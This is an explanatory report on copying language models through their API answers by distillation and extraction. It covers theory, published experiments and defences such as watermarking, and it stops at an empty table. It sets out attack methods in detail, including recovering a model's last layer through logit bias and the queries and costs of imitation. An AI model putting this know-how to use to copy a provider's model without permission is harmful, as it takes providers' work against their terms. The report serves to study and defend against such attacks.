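# Copying an AI model through its answers, and whether watermarks can deter it

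## How a model can be copied through its answers

Model extraction means copying all or part of an AI model by sending it questions and recording its answers. Language models are usually copied by distillation, in which someone collects a strong model's answers and trains a second model to produce similar ones. Researchers call the strong model the teacher and the second model the student, though security papers often call them the victim and the surrogate. Distillation has been a routine engineering method since at least the mid-2010s. It became disputed once companies began selling access to very expensive models while forbidding customers to distil them. In September 2026 US security agencies accused six China-based AI companies of distilling such models on an industrial scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

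Providers can try to stop the copying while it happens. They can also watermark the model's answers with a secret statistical bias in word choice, then test a suspected copy for traces of it. This test comes too late to prevent the copy, so much of its value depends on whether it deters copiers. To judge that, we need to know what a copier gets and how much of the process the provider can see.

### What the interface shows

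Most customers don't have a copy of the model they use. It runs on the provider's servers, and customers' programs send it text and get text back through an API (application programming interface). *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) describes an API by its inputs, the provider's processing and its outputs. The customer writes a prompt and, depending on the provider, may also set standing instructions, adjust how random the word choice is, continue over several turns, or write the opening words of the model's reply (a "prefill"). In between, the provider may filter the text, cut it short, or replace the reasoning trace (the step-by-step working a model writes before its final answer) with a summary. The output is generated text, sometimes with the probabilities the model assigned to candidate tokens (words or pieces of words).

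Everything else stays on the server, including the weights, the model's internal activity and the training data. Providers have also restricted some of the access they once offered. Token probabilities were widely available in early APIs, but many companies restricted them after researchers showed that they helped extraction. Anthropic removed prefill starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and OpenAI shows only summaries of the reasoning of its o-series models. Providers can only restrict so much, because the answers are what they sell. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) notes that the outputs that make a model more useful can also make it easier to imitate.

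Copying a model through its answers is different from stealing its weights, the numbers that training has set. For frontier models, the file that holds the weights runs to terabytes, and whoever gets it has the whole model and needs little more than computing power to run it. The research organisation RAND (2024) counted 38 kinds of attack that could help someone take the weights, from password guessing and bribery to an armed break-in. RAND's list also includes model extraction and model distillation, but these don't require access to the file, so securing it better doesn't prevent them. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), thieves of technology used to need an intrusion, but they can now try to clone some of a model's abilities through legitimate API access. The result is a functional copy, a separate model with its own weights that does what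 the teacher does over some range of tasks.

### From answers to a student

The copier first needs prompts. In *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of copying methods with a pool of 100,000 prompts. Four fifths were messages that real users had sent to chatbots, and the rest came from public collections of questions in mathematics, science, general knowledge and common sense. QEDKS, one of the methods they tested, instead makes its own prompts, using templates and follow-ups to expand three seed questions into a thousand prompts. Because good prompts take effort to obtain, Libon and colleagues count the number of distinct prompts a copier has separately from the number of queries it can send. A copier with more queries than prompts can repeat a prompt when the first answer looks wrong.

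Collecting the answers is easy. A script sends a query q, receives a response r and stores the pair (q, r). The simplest copier, which Jiang's *DistillGuard* (2026) uses as its test case, sends each prompt once and keeps every answer word for word. A more careful copier discards wrong or garbled answers. This filtering happens on the copier's own machines, so the provider can't see it or charge for it.

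The copier then trains the student on the teacher's answers, rarely starting from scratch. In the attack experiments of Liu and colleagues, the teacher was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an openly available model with 70 billion weights, and the student began as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a related model with 8 billion weights. The student could already write fluent English and solve many problems before it was trained on any of the teacher's answers, so a good score after training does not by itself show how much came from the teacher.

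Fine-tuning adjusts the student's weights, written θ, to make the following quantity, the training loss, as small as possible over B pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{B}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\log p_\theta\left(r_{i,t}\mid q_i,\, r_{i,<t}\right)$$

Here $r_{i,t}$ is the t-th token of the i-th answer, $r_{i,<t}$ is the part of that answer before it, and $T_i$ is the answer's length. At each step, the student receives the question and the teacher's answer so far, and the loss increases by the negative logarithm of the probability the student assigns to the token the teacher wrote next. A probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6. Training adds this up over every token of every answer, changes the weights slightly to reduce the total, and repeats. Liu and colleagues leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum, so the student learns to answer the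 questions rather than to write them.

The loss is low when the student assigns high probability to the teacher's text, whether or not the text is correct. If the teacher wrote that 7 × 8 = 54, the loss falls as the student assigns more probability to 54. The loss is summed over all the tokens, so training also pushes the student to match the teacher's phrasing, layout and any hidden bias in word choice, which is how a watermark can get into a copy.

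This recipe predates the dispute. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, trained small translation models on sentences that a large one had generated. They compared this with an older version in which the student learns to match the teacher's full list of probabilities at each word. If the teacher would continue a sentence with "doctor" 60% of the time and "physician" 30% of the time, the full list shows both probabilities at once, whereas an API that returns only text shows one word. But Kim and Rush also point out that, if the answers are random samples from the teacher, the loss on them equals on average the loss for matching the teacher's entire distribution over answers. Hiding the probabilities therefore reduces what a student can learn from each answer, but a student with enough samples would still be training toward the same target.

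### Parameters, outputs and skills

"Copying a model" can mean quite different things. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes these meanings for image classifiers, and its terms also apply fairly well to language models.

A copier might want the model's exact parameters, but for many kinds of network, queries alone can never reveal them. Suppose an artificial neuron passes on only positive signals, with an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3. It multiplies positive inputs by 6, just as it would with weights of 4 and 1.5. Both versions give the same answer to every query, so answers can at most identify a family of networks that behave identically. Even that is out of reach in practice for large models. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues,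 2025) reports that complete recovery remains impractical at billions of parameters, though attackers can sometimes recover components.

A less ambitious copier wants the same outputs as the teacher, or only the same skills. Fidelity measures the first, as the share of questions on which the student's answer agrees with the teacher's, right or wrong. Capability measures the second, as the share the student answers correctly. If the teacher gets eight out of ten sums right, a student that reproduces all ten answers, including the two mistakes, has 100% fidelity and 80% capability. A student that solves all ten sums correctly has 100% capability but only 80% fidelity, although most people would call it the better model.

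In practice, too, students with similar accuracy can differ widely in fidelity. Free text almost never matches word for word, so Liu and colleagues measured fidelity with a similarity score on which 1 is a perfect match and unrelated texts score around 0. With a thousand queries each, a method called Model Leeching produced a student with 61.05% average accuracy on six standard tests and a similarity of 0.073, while QEDKS produced one with 59.10% and 0.349. The two-point gap in accuracy is too small to support much of a conclusion, but the gap in similarity is large. A plausible cause is that Model Leeching strips each response down to the bare answer before training, while QEDKS trains on the full text.

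High fidelity is also hard to reach. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction*, a 2024 paper, cites an experiment in which the copier had the original training data and all the training settings, yet the best replica agreed with the original only 93.4% of the time, because training involves chance. Most commercial copiers have little need for high fidelity. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish thieves, who want a working product, from attackers on reconnaissance, who want a close replica to practise attacking before they attack the original. But much of the evidence that could expose a thief, such as shared mistakes or a watermark's bias in word choice, depends on fidelity. A thief who reproduces the original's skill but not its wording may therefore leave less of this evidence.

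### An ordinary method and ordinary queries

Kim and Rush used distillation to make translation models small enough to be practical, not to copy someone else's product. Their best student ran ten times faster than its teacher with little loss of quality, and some students could run on a standard smartphone. Companies still distil for this reason. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), a post accusing three Chinese laboratories of abuse, calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method" and notes that leading laboratories distil their own models to make cheaper versions. Google sells distillation as a cloud service, but its terms forbid distilling Gemini without permission. US officials make a similar distinction. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), President Trump's technology adviser Michael Kratsios said that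 legitimate distillation "plays a vital role" in open innovation, in the same week that the administration accused the Chinese company Moonshot of using the method to copy Anthropic's Fable model.

So when copying is wrong, it is wrong because the provider did not permit it, which is hard to detect in the traffic. A single pair (q, r) is the same whether the customer reads it or trains on it, and the provider does not see which happens. Anthropic gives an example of a prompt like those it saw in copying campaigns, which tells the model to act as an expert data analyst and to support its findings with complete, transparent reasoning. Any bank or retailer might send that prompt. Anthropic writes that the pattern revealed the campaigns, because variations on such a prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

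### Where a provider can act

A provider can first act against copying before it receives any queries, when it decides who gets an account and how much each account may use. It can check identities, block certain regions and limit the rate of queries. These measures make large-scale copying harder, but copiers can open more accounts, and small-scale copying fits within normal use. Liu and colleagues trained most of their student models on only a thousand queries, and a limit low enough to prevent that would drive away paying businesses.

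After giving a customer access, the provider can still choose which queries to answer. With query detection, it tries to distinguish copying from ordinary use and block the copying, using only the requests and the associated account data. If it mistakes ordinary use for copying, it refuses an honest customer.

A provider can also change the answers it returns by withholding token probabilities, summarising the reasoning or altering the wording. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons for altering the wording. Anti-distillation rewrites answers so that a student model learns less from them, while keeping them correct for the customer. Watermarking adds a mark that the provider hopes to find later in the student model, without reducing what the student learns. In both cases, the provider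 cannot control the text after sending it, so the copier can filter or paraphrase it.

The remaining option is to examine the student after the copy has been made, if the provider can find and query it. The provider can test the suspect model for an inherited watermark, or check whether its answers resemble the teacher's more closely than unrelated models' answers do.

### Preventing, detecting, proving, deterring

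Whether a defence works depends on its goal, such as prevention or detection. Prevention means that the copier fails to get a useful student model, or has to spend so much money or effort that copying isn't worthwhile. Detection means that the provider has good reason to believe copying is happening or has happened. A strong suspicion is enough for the provider to close an account, and it doesn't have to show its evidence to anyone outside the company.

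Proof has to convince a third party, such as a court or a government, even when the suspect disputes it, so the rate of false alarms must be known. Proof also requires more than one finding, because showing that a model learned from certain outputs does not show who collected them (the problem of attribution) or that the collector had no right to do so. A defence can do well by one of these standards and fail by another. For example, a rate limit may prevent some copying but provides no proof that copying took place. A watermark may provide that proof, though it does not directly prevent copying.

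Deterrence depends on what the copier expects before it sends its first query. Roughly, a copier that stands to gain G will hold back if p × S is larger than G, where S is everything it would lose if sanctioned and p is the chance of being sanctioned, as the copier judges it. That chance is the product of several others: that the provider notices the copying, that the evidence convinces an outsider, that it points to the right party, and that a penalty can reach that party. If each were one half, p would be one sixteenth, and S would have to be more than sixteen times G. A better watermark test improves only some of those factors, and it doesn't help against a copier that no court can reach. A watermark can also deter only copiers who know that answers may carry one, and that knowledge gives them a reason to try to remove the watermark before training.

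## What theory says answers give away

For some simple models, a few dozen answers are enough to recover everything. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed this for logistic regression, a standard way of sorting inputs into two classes, such as spam and ordinary mail. The model multiplies each of d input numbers by a weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and converts the total into a probability p. Undoing the conversion gives

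$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = w\cdot x + b$$

where x is the list of inputs, w is the list of weights, and w·x multiplies them pair by pair and adds the products. A customer who receives p can work out the left side. The right side is linear in the d + 1 unknown numbers, so d + 1 well-chosen queries determine all of them.

Suppose a provider's model has two inputs, with secret weights w = (2, −1) and b = 0.5. Three queries recover it:

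| Query | Returned p | log(p/(1−p)) | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.5 | b = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.5 | w₁ + b = 2.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.5 | w₂ + b = −0.5 |

Subtracting b gives w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −1. The copier now has the provider's actual weights and can reproduce the model's answer to any input. Only one set of weights fits the answers, because logistic regression has no hidden neurons where a change in one weight could cancel a change in another.

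Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average, and at most 113, to copy each of their two-class test models. The count depends on the number of inputs the model takes, not on how much training data the owner used, so a model that was expensive to build can still cost a few cents to copy. Small neural networks were harder to copy because their equations aren't linear, but numerical fitting still worked. For a network with 2,225 unknown weights, 11,125 queries produced a copy that agreed with the original on 99.96% of test inputs.

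The researchers also attacked two commercial services, using models they had trained in their own accounts to stand in for a victim's. On Amazon, they used 650 queries to copy a model that recognised handwritten digits, which took 70 seconds and cost seven cents. BigML sold access to decision trees, which sort an input through a series of questions until it reaches an end point, called a leaf. Equation-solving doesn't work on trees, but the confidence score was nearly unique to each leaf. By changing one input at a time and watching for a new score, the researchers could find the question at each branch. They copied a tree with 26 leaves in under eleven minutes, using 1,150 queries. Both copies matched their originals on every input tested.

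One defence is to return less information with each answer. Rounding the scores to four or five decimal places had no effect on the equation-solving attack. Rounding to two or three weakened it, but it still did far better than copying from labels alone ("spam" or "not spam"). Returning only labels increased the number of queries needed but did not prevent copying. Copying a two-class linear model took about 2,050 queries on average, some 50 times as many as with scores, and copying a small neural network took 108,200 for about 99% agreement. At Amazon's price of $0.0001 a query, the linear model would cost about 20 cents to copy and the neural network about $11.

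### Copying from labels is a learning problem

A copier who sees only labels must search for the boundary between the classes, because labels alone give no equations to solve. Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* that this is the same task as active learning, in which a program learns by choosing examples and asking for their labels. In extraction, the labels come from the provider's model instead of a person or an experiment. So any algorithm that can learn a type of function by asking for the labels of q examples it makes up can also copy such a function in q queries. The number of queries needed then depends on how hard the function is to learn.

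Suppose a model approves every applicant whose score, between 0 and 1, is above a secret cut-off. A copier who queries random scores needs about 1/ε queries to locate the cut-off to within ε, or around a thousand for a precision of 0.001. A copier who always queries the midpoint of the remaining range needs only ten for the same precision, because ten halvings divide the range by 1,024. With d inputs and a flat boundary, the number of queries grows roughly as d/ε if they are random and d·log(1/ε) if they are chosen. Chandrasekaran and colleagues copied a classifier with 64 inputs almost exactly in 900 queries, which would cost nine cents at Amazon's price.

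The same theory shows why random errors are a poor defence. If the provider flips each label with some probability ρ below one half, the copier can repeat each query and take the majority answer. This multiplies the number of queries by a factor that grows as 1/(1−2ρ)², times a logarithm. At ρ = 0.4, two answers in five are wrong, which would make the service nearly useless to customers, yet the researchers still copied the 64-input classifier for $3.65. They also tested a subtler defence that answers each query with a slightly different but still accurate model. It defeated the algorithms that choose their queries, but an ordinary learner using random queries succeeded.

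These large savings come from simple boundaries. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) disputes how much clever querying adds for complex models. It reports that on a common image benchmark, the best active-learning methods improved results by at most 7% when they could label 5% of the images. It attributes the small query counts in extraction papers mostly to data the attacker already had. The neural-network experiments of Tramèr and colleagues fit this view, since adaptive queries did little better than random ones. Language models are far more complex, and their copiers usually start from a capable student model, so what the copier already has probably matters more than how cleverly it chooses queries.

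### How output scores exposed a language model's last layer

Nobody has solved for all the weights of a large language model, but in 2024 researchers recovered one layer of several commercial ones. By its last step, a language model has condensed the text so far into a list of h numbers, where h is the model's width. It multiplies this list by a matrix W with one row for each of the l tokens in its vocabulary. This gives l scores, called logits, which the model converts into probabilities for the next token. The vocabulary is much larger than the width. In the open model LLaMA 7B, for example, h is 4,096 and l is 32,000.

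The scores therefore can't vary freely. In a model with width 2 and three tokens, for example, the rows of W might be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). If the condensed text is (a, b), the scores are a, b and a + b. The third score is the sum of the other two for every prompt, so all possible answers lie on a plane in three-dimensional space. An outsider who collects several answers will find that two of them are enough to build all the others, and can infer that the width is 2.

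Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, did this at full scale. They arranged the scores from n prompts as the columns of a matrix Q. Since Q = WH, where H holds the condensed texts, Q has at most h independent columns, however many prompts the copier sends. Rounding errors make these columns hard to count directly, so they used singular value decomposition, which measures how much Q varies in each independent direction. The measurements drop sharply after about the h-th direction. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with width 2,048, the drop came at 2,047.

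The same calculation yields the last layer, W, up to an unknown h × h matrix G. If a model's last layer were WG instead, and its earlier layers multiplied the condensed text by the inverse of G, it would give exactly the same scores as the original, so no query could distinguish the two.

No commercial API returned all the scores. OpenAI's returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let customers steer the output by adding a bias to the scores of chosen tokens. The researchers used the bias to push four tokens at a time into the top five, beside a token that was already there. Subtracting the bias gave the four scores relative to that token, and they repeated this across the vocabulary. With OpenAI's permission, they found that its ada and babbage models had widths of 1,024 and 2,048, and recovered their last layers for $4 and $12. They also found the width of gpt-3.5-turbo,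 which OpenAI confirmed and asked them to keep secret. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) discovered the same weakness at about the same time and published an estimate of about 4,096 for that width in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*.

OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues had suggested removing the bias option, or refusing requests that combined it with log-probabilities, because the combination made the attack ten times cheaper. Hiding only the log-probabilities would not have stopped the attack, because the researchers could still work out each score by adjusting the biases until one token just overtook another, which took about four queries per score.

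Carlini and colleagues took only the last layer, a small part of each model. In LLaMA 7B, that layer holds about 131 million of 7 billion weights, or 2%. They saw no obvious way to reach the layers beneath, because those aren't linear. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) describes another obstacle, using a toy network. In one of the network's hidden matrices, 1,792 of the 2,048 weights could change without affecting any output, because the network's inputs never exercised them. If large models are similar, outputs alone could never determine many of their weights.

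### What text alone still allows

An API that returns only text, with no scores and no bias option, makes this method impractical. A copier could try to estimate the scores by repeating a prompt and counting the tokens returned. But a token with a probability of one in a million appears about once in a million tries, and the linear algebra needs accurate scores for thousands of tokens on thousands of prompts.

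A student model can learn the teacher's skills without seeing its probabilities because, as Kim and Rush pointed out, enough sampled text can take their place. Hiding the probabilities therefore protects the teacher's weights but doesn't stop someone from copying its skills.

Some theory suggests that functional copying from text could be too hard in principle, but not strongly enough to reassure a provider. Liu and Moitra (2024), in *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*, proved that an efficient algorithm can copy any language model with a certain simple structure if the copier can query it on openings of its own choice. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, extended this to a more realistic structure. Their result concerns a huge table of the model's scores, with a row for every opening and a column for every continuation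 and next token. If a few rows are enough to approximate all the others, an efficient algorithm can learn a close copy by querying the scores. If the copier has only random samples of the model's text, however, learning a copy can require solving a problem that researchers widely believe no efficient algorithm can solve, even when the table is built from just two rows.

That contrast shows how much scores and chosen queries can help in the worst case. A text-only API lies in between, because the copier chooses the prompts but sees only samples. We can't infer much about a model that writes emails and computer code from one built to hide a hard puzzle. The positive result doesn't quite fit real models either. Golowich and colleagues' theorem assumes that the error of the approximation falls much faster than it did in the small open model they measured. There, the error shrank only as the number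 of rows to the power −0.1, so halving it would take about a thousand times as many rows.

### The distillation game

A provider that must show useful text may still be able to choose text that teaches less. Allouah and colleagues treat this as a game between a provider and a copier. Given a prompt x, the unaltered teacher produces each answer y with probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. The provider may release answers from an altered distribution, $\pi_{\text{rel}}$. The copier may then discard some released answers and give others extra weight, so its student effectively trains on a third distribution, $\pi_{\text{eff}}$.

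Each side can make only limited changes. The game measures them with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D(\pi\,\|\,\pi') = \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi'(y)}$$

which is zero when the distributions are the same and grows as π favours answers that are rare under π′. The teacher's fidelity budget, ε, limits the average divergence of $\pi_{\text{rel}}$ from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so that customers still get roughly the answers they would have had. The student's adaptation budget, ρ, limits the average divergence of $\pi_{\text{eff}}$ from $\pi_{\text{rel}}$. With ρ = 0, the student trains on whatever it receives.

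The last ingredient is a number v(x, y) for how much an answer helps the student. One way to estimate it is to ask how far a small training step on that answer would reduce the student's errors on the task the copier cares about. The provider chooses $\pi_{\text{rel}}$ to make the average value low, knowing that the copier will then choose $\pi_{\text{eff}}$ to make it high:

$$\min_{\pi_{\text{rel}}}\;\max_{\pi_{\text{eff}}}\;\mathbb{E}\,[v(x,y)]$$

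The main theorem gives each side's best response when the other's choice is fixed:

$$\pi^*_{\text{rel}}(y\mid x)\propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{-\lambda v(x,y)}, \qquad \pi^*_{\text{eff}}(y\mid x)\propto \pi_{\text{rel}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\eta v(x,y)}$$

The symbol ∝ means the right side must be rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. The more the copier can learn from an answer, the less often the provider gives it and the more weight the copier puts on it. The numbers λ and η set how strong these adjustments are, and larger budgets allow larger values. Mathematicians call this reweighting an exponential tilt.

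Suppose a teacher shows full working in half its answers to a mathematics problem and gives only the result in the other half. Let v be 1 for answers with working and 0 for the rest. With λ = 1, the provider multiplies the probability of working by e⁻¹, about 0.37, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. Working then appears in 27% of answers, which uses a fidelity budget of about 0.11. A copier with η = 1 multiplies the 27% by e, about 2.72, and rescales, which restores it to exactly 50% and uses an adaptation budget of about 0.12.

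The two tilts cancel whenever η equals λ and both sides use the same v. To restore an even mixture by discarding answers, the copier would keep, out of every thousand answers, all 269 that include working and 269 bare results. In this example, the defence nearly doubles the number of queries needed to collect the same training set, but it doesn't prevent copying. Allouah and colleagues also found in experiments that students that reweighted the answers recovered much of what a defence had seemed to withhold.

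The copier can only reweight answers that the provider releases. If the teacher never shows its working, the copier can't recover it with any choice of η, but honest customers lose it too. If all answers teach equally well, v is constant, so the tilt cancels out in the rescaling and the provider gains nothing. Altering answers therefore helps the provider most when some answers teach much more than others and customers don't particularly want the ones that teach most. Customers often do want those answers when they contain mathematical working or corrections to computer code.

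The theorem doesn't prove that usefulness and copyability always go together, because the game measures usefulness only by closeness to the original answers. Two answers might serve a customer equally well while teaching a student very different amounts, and a provider could then switch between them without making the answers noticeably less useful to the customer. Experiments are needed to find out whether such pairs are common.

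The theorem also takes v as given, although a provider rarely knows which student the copier will train and must estimate v using a substitute. It assumes a finite set of possible answers and a copier who only reweights the data it has, without sending new prompts or adding data from elsewhere. A real copier can do both, so the theorem may understate the threat. Each formula gives a reply to an opponent whose strategy is fixed. A provider that anticipates the copier's reply faces a harder problem. Allouah and colleagues prove that a best strategy exists for it, at least when the sets of prompts and answers are finite.

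### How many queries a frontier skill takes

None of this theory gives the number of queries needed to copy a skill such as a leading model's ability to find bugs in software. Equation-solving relates the number of queries to the number of unknown weights, but a copier who wants the skill doesn't need to match the weights. Active learning relates the number of queries to the difficulty of the function, and nobody has a usable measure of that difficulty for finding bugs. The guarantee from Golowich and colleagues requires scores that many providers now withhold. Even with those scores, it establishes only that the number of queries grows as some fixed power of quantities such as the text's length, and that number could still be enormous.

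The distillation game doesn't account for how many answers a copier collects. Its objective is the average value of an answer, so ten answers count the same as ten million, and the hundredth example of a trick is worth as much as the first. In real training, the value of another example falls as the student learns and depends on what the student knew at the start. Two copiers with different starting models could need very different numbers of queries to learn the same skill. A provider therefore can't calculate a safe query limit from theory. It has to train students on increasing numbers of its own model's answers and test what they have learned.

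## Experiments on how good the copies are

Researchers were running such experiments on image classifiers years before ChatGPT. In *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) copied four classifiers, including one that sorted photographs of birds into 200 species. To copy it, they sent it 60,000 pictures from a large general collection that had separate categories for almost none of those species. For each picture, the classifier returned probabilities for the 200 species, even if the picture showed something other than a bird.

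The student learned from these odd answers and then identified 68.0% of real birds correctly, against the teacher's 76.5%. Across the four classifiers in *Knockoff Nets*, copies trained on randomly chosen general pictures reached 81% to 96% of their teachers' accuracy. The researchers also spent $30 on queries to a commercial service that describes faces, and their copy performed 76% to 82% as well as the service. The copier had some help, however, because the method assumed that the service returned a full list of probabilities and that the student began as a capable, publicly available image model, as *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) pointed out.

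Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, did something similar with text. Their teachers were versions of BERT, an openly available language model, that they had trained for narrow tasks such as judging whether a sentence is positive or negative. One query read "cent 1977, preparation (120 remote Program finance add broader protection", which the teacher judged to be 76.54% negative. A student trained on 67,349 such strings, for about $62, judged 90.1% of real sentences correctly, against the teacher's 93.1%. The gap was larger on harder tasks. When the task was to find the answer to a question in a paragraph, the teacher scored 90.6 out of 100, a student trained on random words scored 79.1, and one trained on Wikipedia paragraphs with nonsense questions scored 86.1. Hiding the teacher's probabilities lowered the students' scores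 by less than one point on each of the three tasks where the researchers tried it.

Nonsense questions worked mainly because the student had already been trained on English text. Krishna and colleagues repeated the question-answering experiment with a small network that started from random weights. It scored 70.3 when it learned from the teacher's answers to real questions, but only 54.0 when the questions were nonsense. Starting the student from a better language model than the teacher's raised its score on the Wikipedia queries from 86.1 to 89.2.

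### Imitating ChatGPT

Copying a chatbot means imitating open-ended text, rather than a classifier's choices from a short list of labels. In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (March 2023) trained LLaMA 7B, a small model from Meta, on 52,000 examples of following instructions. They reported that it behaved much like OpenAI's text-davinci-003 in a preliminary evaluation, and that it would cost less than $600 to reproduce. Other groups made similar copies, including Vicuna, whose developers claimed it had 90% of ChatGPT's quality.

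Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested these claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by training their own copies of ChatGPT. Their main training set came from tens of thousands of ChatGPT conversations that users had already posted online, so they didn't need to query ChatGPT for it. About 70 crowd workers compared the copies' answers with ChatGPT's without knowing which was which, and rated roughly 70% of the copies' answers as equal or better.

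Tests with known answers gave very different results. The table shows scores on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions whose answers can be found in Wikipedia. ChatGPT scored 31.

| Training on ChatGPT's answers | 7-billion-weight student | 13-billion-weight student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad mix of conversations | 10 | 15 |
| About 6,000 questions and answers like those in the test | 22 | 27 |

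Broad imitation made both students worse, while narrow imitation, with far fewer examples, closed about a third of the gap to ChatGPT for the smaller student and nearly two thirds for the larger one.

The crowd workers had probably responded to style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA also used one 13% of the time before it was trained on ChatGPT's answers, and the copy with the most training did so 81% of the time. ChatGPT used a list again in 83% of second answers, so the copy nearly matched ChatGPT's own consistency. The copy also picked up ChatGPT's confident tone. In one example, it compared two machine-learning methods in the same layout as ChatGPT but got every point wrong. Such a copy is a poor product, but it may carry plenty of evidence of where it came from, because watermarks, like style, affect word choice.

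Gudibande and colleagues argued that a modest amount of fine-tuning mostly improves how a model uses information from its original training. In their experiments, that training used about a thousand times more text than the imitation data contained, so the imitation models had little chance of matching the copied model's factual knowledge. They concluded that a copier would need either an enormous and varied set of answers or a better starting model. They acknowledged that they had tried only simple ways of collecting data and trained only by direct imitation.

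Since then, copiers have been able to start from much stronger open models, and researchers have found ways to get more from each answer. Suppose a teacher multiplies 17 by 24. If it returns only "408", the student gets one number. If it also writes that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 4 is 68 and that these add up to 408, the student gets a method that works on other problems. *TraceForge* (2026) cites two well-known uses of this idea. Orca was trained on larger models' explanations, and the makers of DeepSeek-R1 used selected reasoning data to pass its reasoning ability to smaller models. Zhang (2026) notes in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* that training on such written-out reasoning can transfer much of a teacher's reasoning ability and works far better than training on final answers alone. A student can reuse a method on new problems but has to learn most facts one at a time,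 so the 2023 result seems a better guide to copying facts than to copying methods.

### Six ways to copy a language model

The early experiments used different models, prompts and budgets, which makes it hard to tell a good copying method from a favourable set-up. The October 2026 benchmark by Liu and colleagues removes some of these differences. It compared six methods of copying Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each using only text and limited to 1,000 queries.

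The simplest method, SeqKD, trains the student directly on the teacher's text, as Kim and Rush described. Model Leeching and QEDKS do the same, but Model Leeching reduces the text to bare answers and QEDKS makes up its own prompts. The other three methods also use the student's own attempts. SODA starts with a student trained by SeqKD, has it answer the same prompts, and trains it to prefer the teacher's answers to its own. LoRD repeatedly samples pairs of answers from the student and trains it on comparisons involving those answers and the teacher's. GAD trains another model to tell the teacher's answers from the student's, and uses that model's output to train the student to answer more like the teacher.

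The six accuracy tests include MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, and GSM8K, which has school mathematics problems. The fidelity scores come from 3,000 other prompts. Liu and colleagues also measured repetition, the share of an answer's four-word sequences that had already appeared earlier in the answer.

| Method | Average accuracy (%) | MMLU (%) | GSM8K (%) | Fidelity | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
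| SODA | 61.12 | 58.47 | 85.06 | 0.338 | 0.122 |
| SeqKD | 61.10 | 58.64 | 84.84 | 0.337 | 0.124 |
| Model Leeching | 61.05 | 63.35 | 77.48 | 0.073 | 0.055 |
| QEDKS | 59.10 | 58.52 | 84.08 | 0.349 | 0.119 |
| LoRD | 57.41 | 46.40 | 84.46 | 0.289 | 0.188 |
| GAD | 55.80 | 35.10 | 86.05 | 0.148 | 0.563 |

Plain imitation did as well as any of the more elaborate methods. SODA's lead of 0.02 points is too small to matter, and LoRD and GAD did worse. GAD had the best score in mathematics but scored only 35.10% on MMLU, where random guessing would give 25%. More than half of the four-word sequences in its answers were repeats. The ranking also depends on the measure used. For example, QEDKS came first in fidelity but fourth in accuracy.

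Even gaps of two or three points may be noise. Liu and colleagues report 61.10% for plain imitation in one experiment and 58.29% in another with the same two models and the same number of queries. The ranking also changes with the models. QEDKS trailed plain imitation by 2.0 points with the Llama models, but beat it by 5.7 points with the pair of Alibaba's Qwen models used to test defences. The prompts may not be the only reason for that lead, because the QEDKS student went through its data twice and with a learning rate ten times as high. The success of the defences also varied with the copying method.

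A bigger problem is that Liu and colleagues give no accuracy for the untrained Llama student, so their results don't show how much any method added. The best substitute is the student they trained by plain imitation on 100 queries. It trained on those answers once, in groups of 32, so its weights were adjusted at most four times. It can hardly have changed from the model Meta released, yet it scored 60.70%. If the untrained student scored about the same, another 900 queries added less than half a point.

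With 100 queries, the student had a fidelity of 0.343, slightly above the 0.337 it had with 1,000. Meta made both the student and the teacher, so they probably answered alike before any copying began. On a separate set of 508 multiple-choice questions, the untrained Qwen student picked the same option as its teacher 27.8% of the time, while the students trained by SeqKD and SODA did so about 25% of the time. A provider that treated resemblance as proof of copying could therefore accuse a model that had never seen its answers.

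### Why more queries did not help

Liu and colleagues repeated four of the methods with 100 and 10,000 queries. The scores in this table don't always rise with the number of queries, so copying well takes more than collecting enough answers.

| Method | Accuracy, 100 queries | 1,000 | 10,000 | Fidelity, 100 queries | 1,000 | 10,000 |
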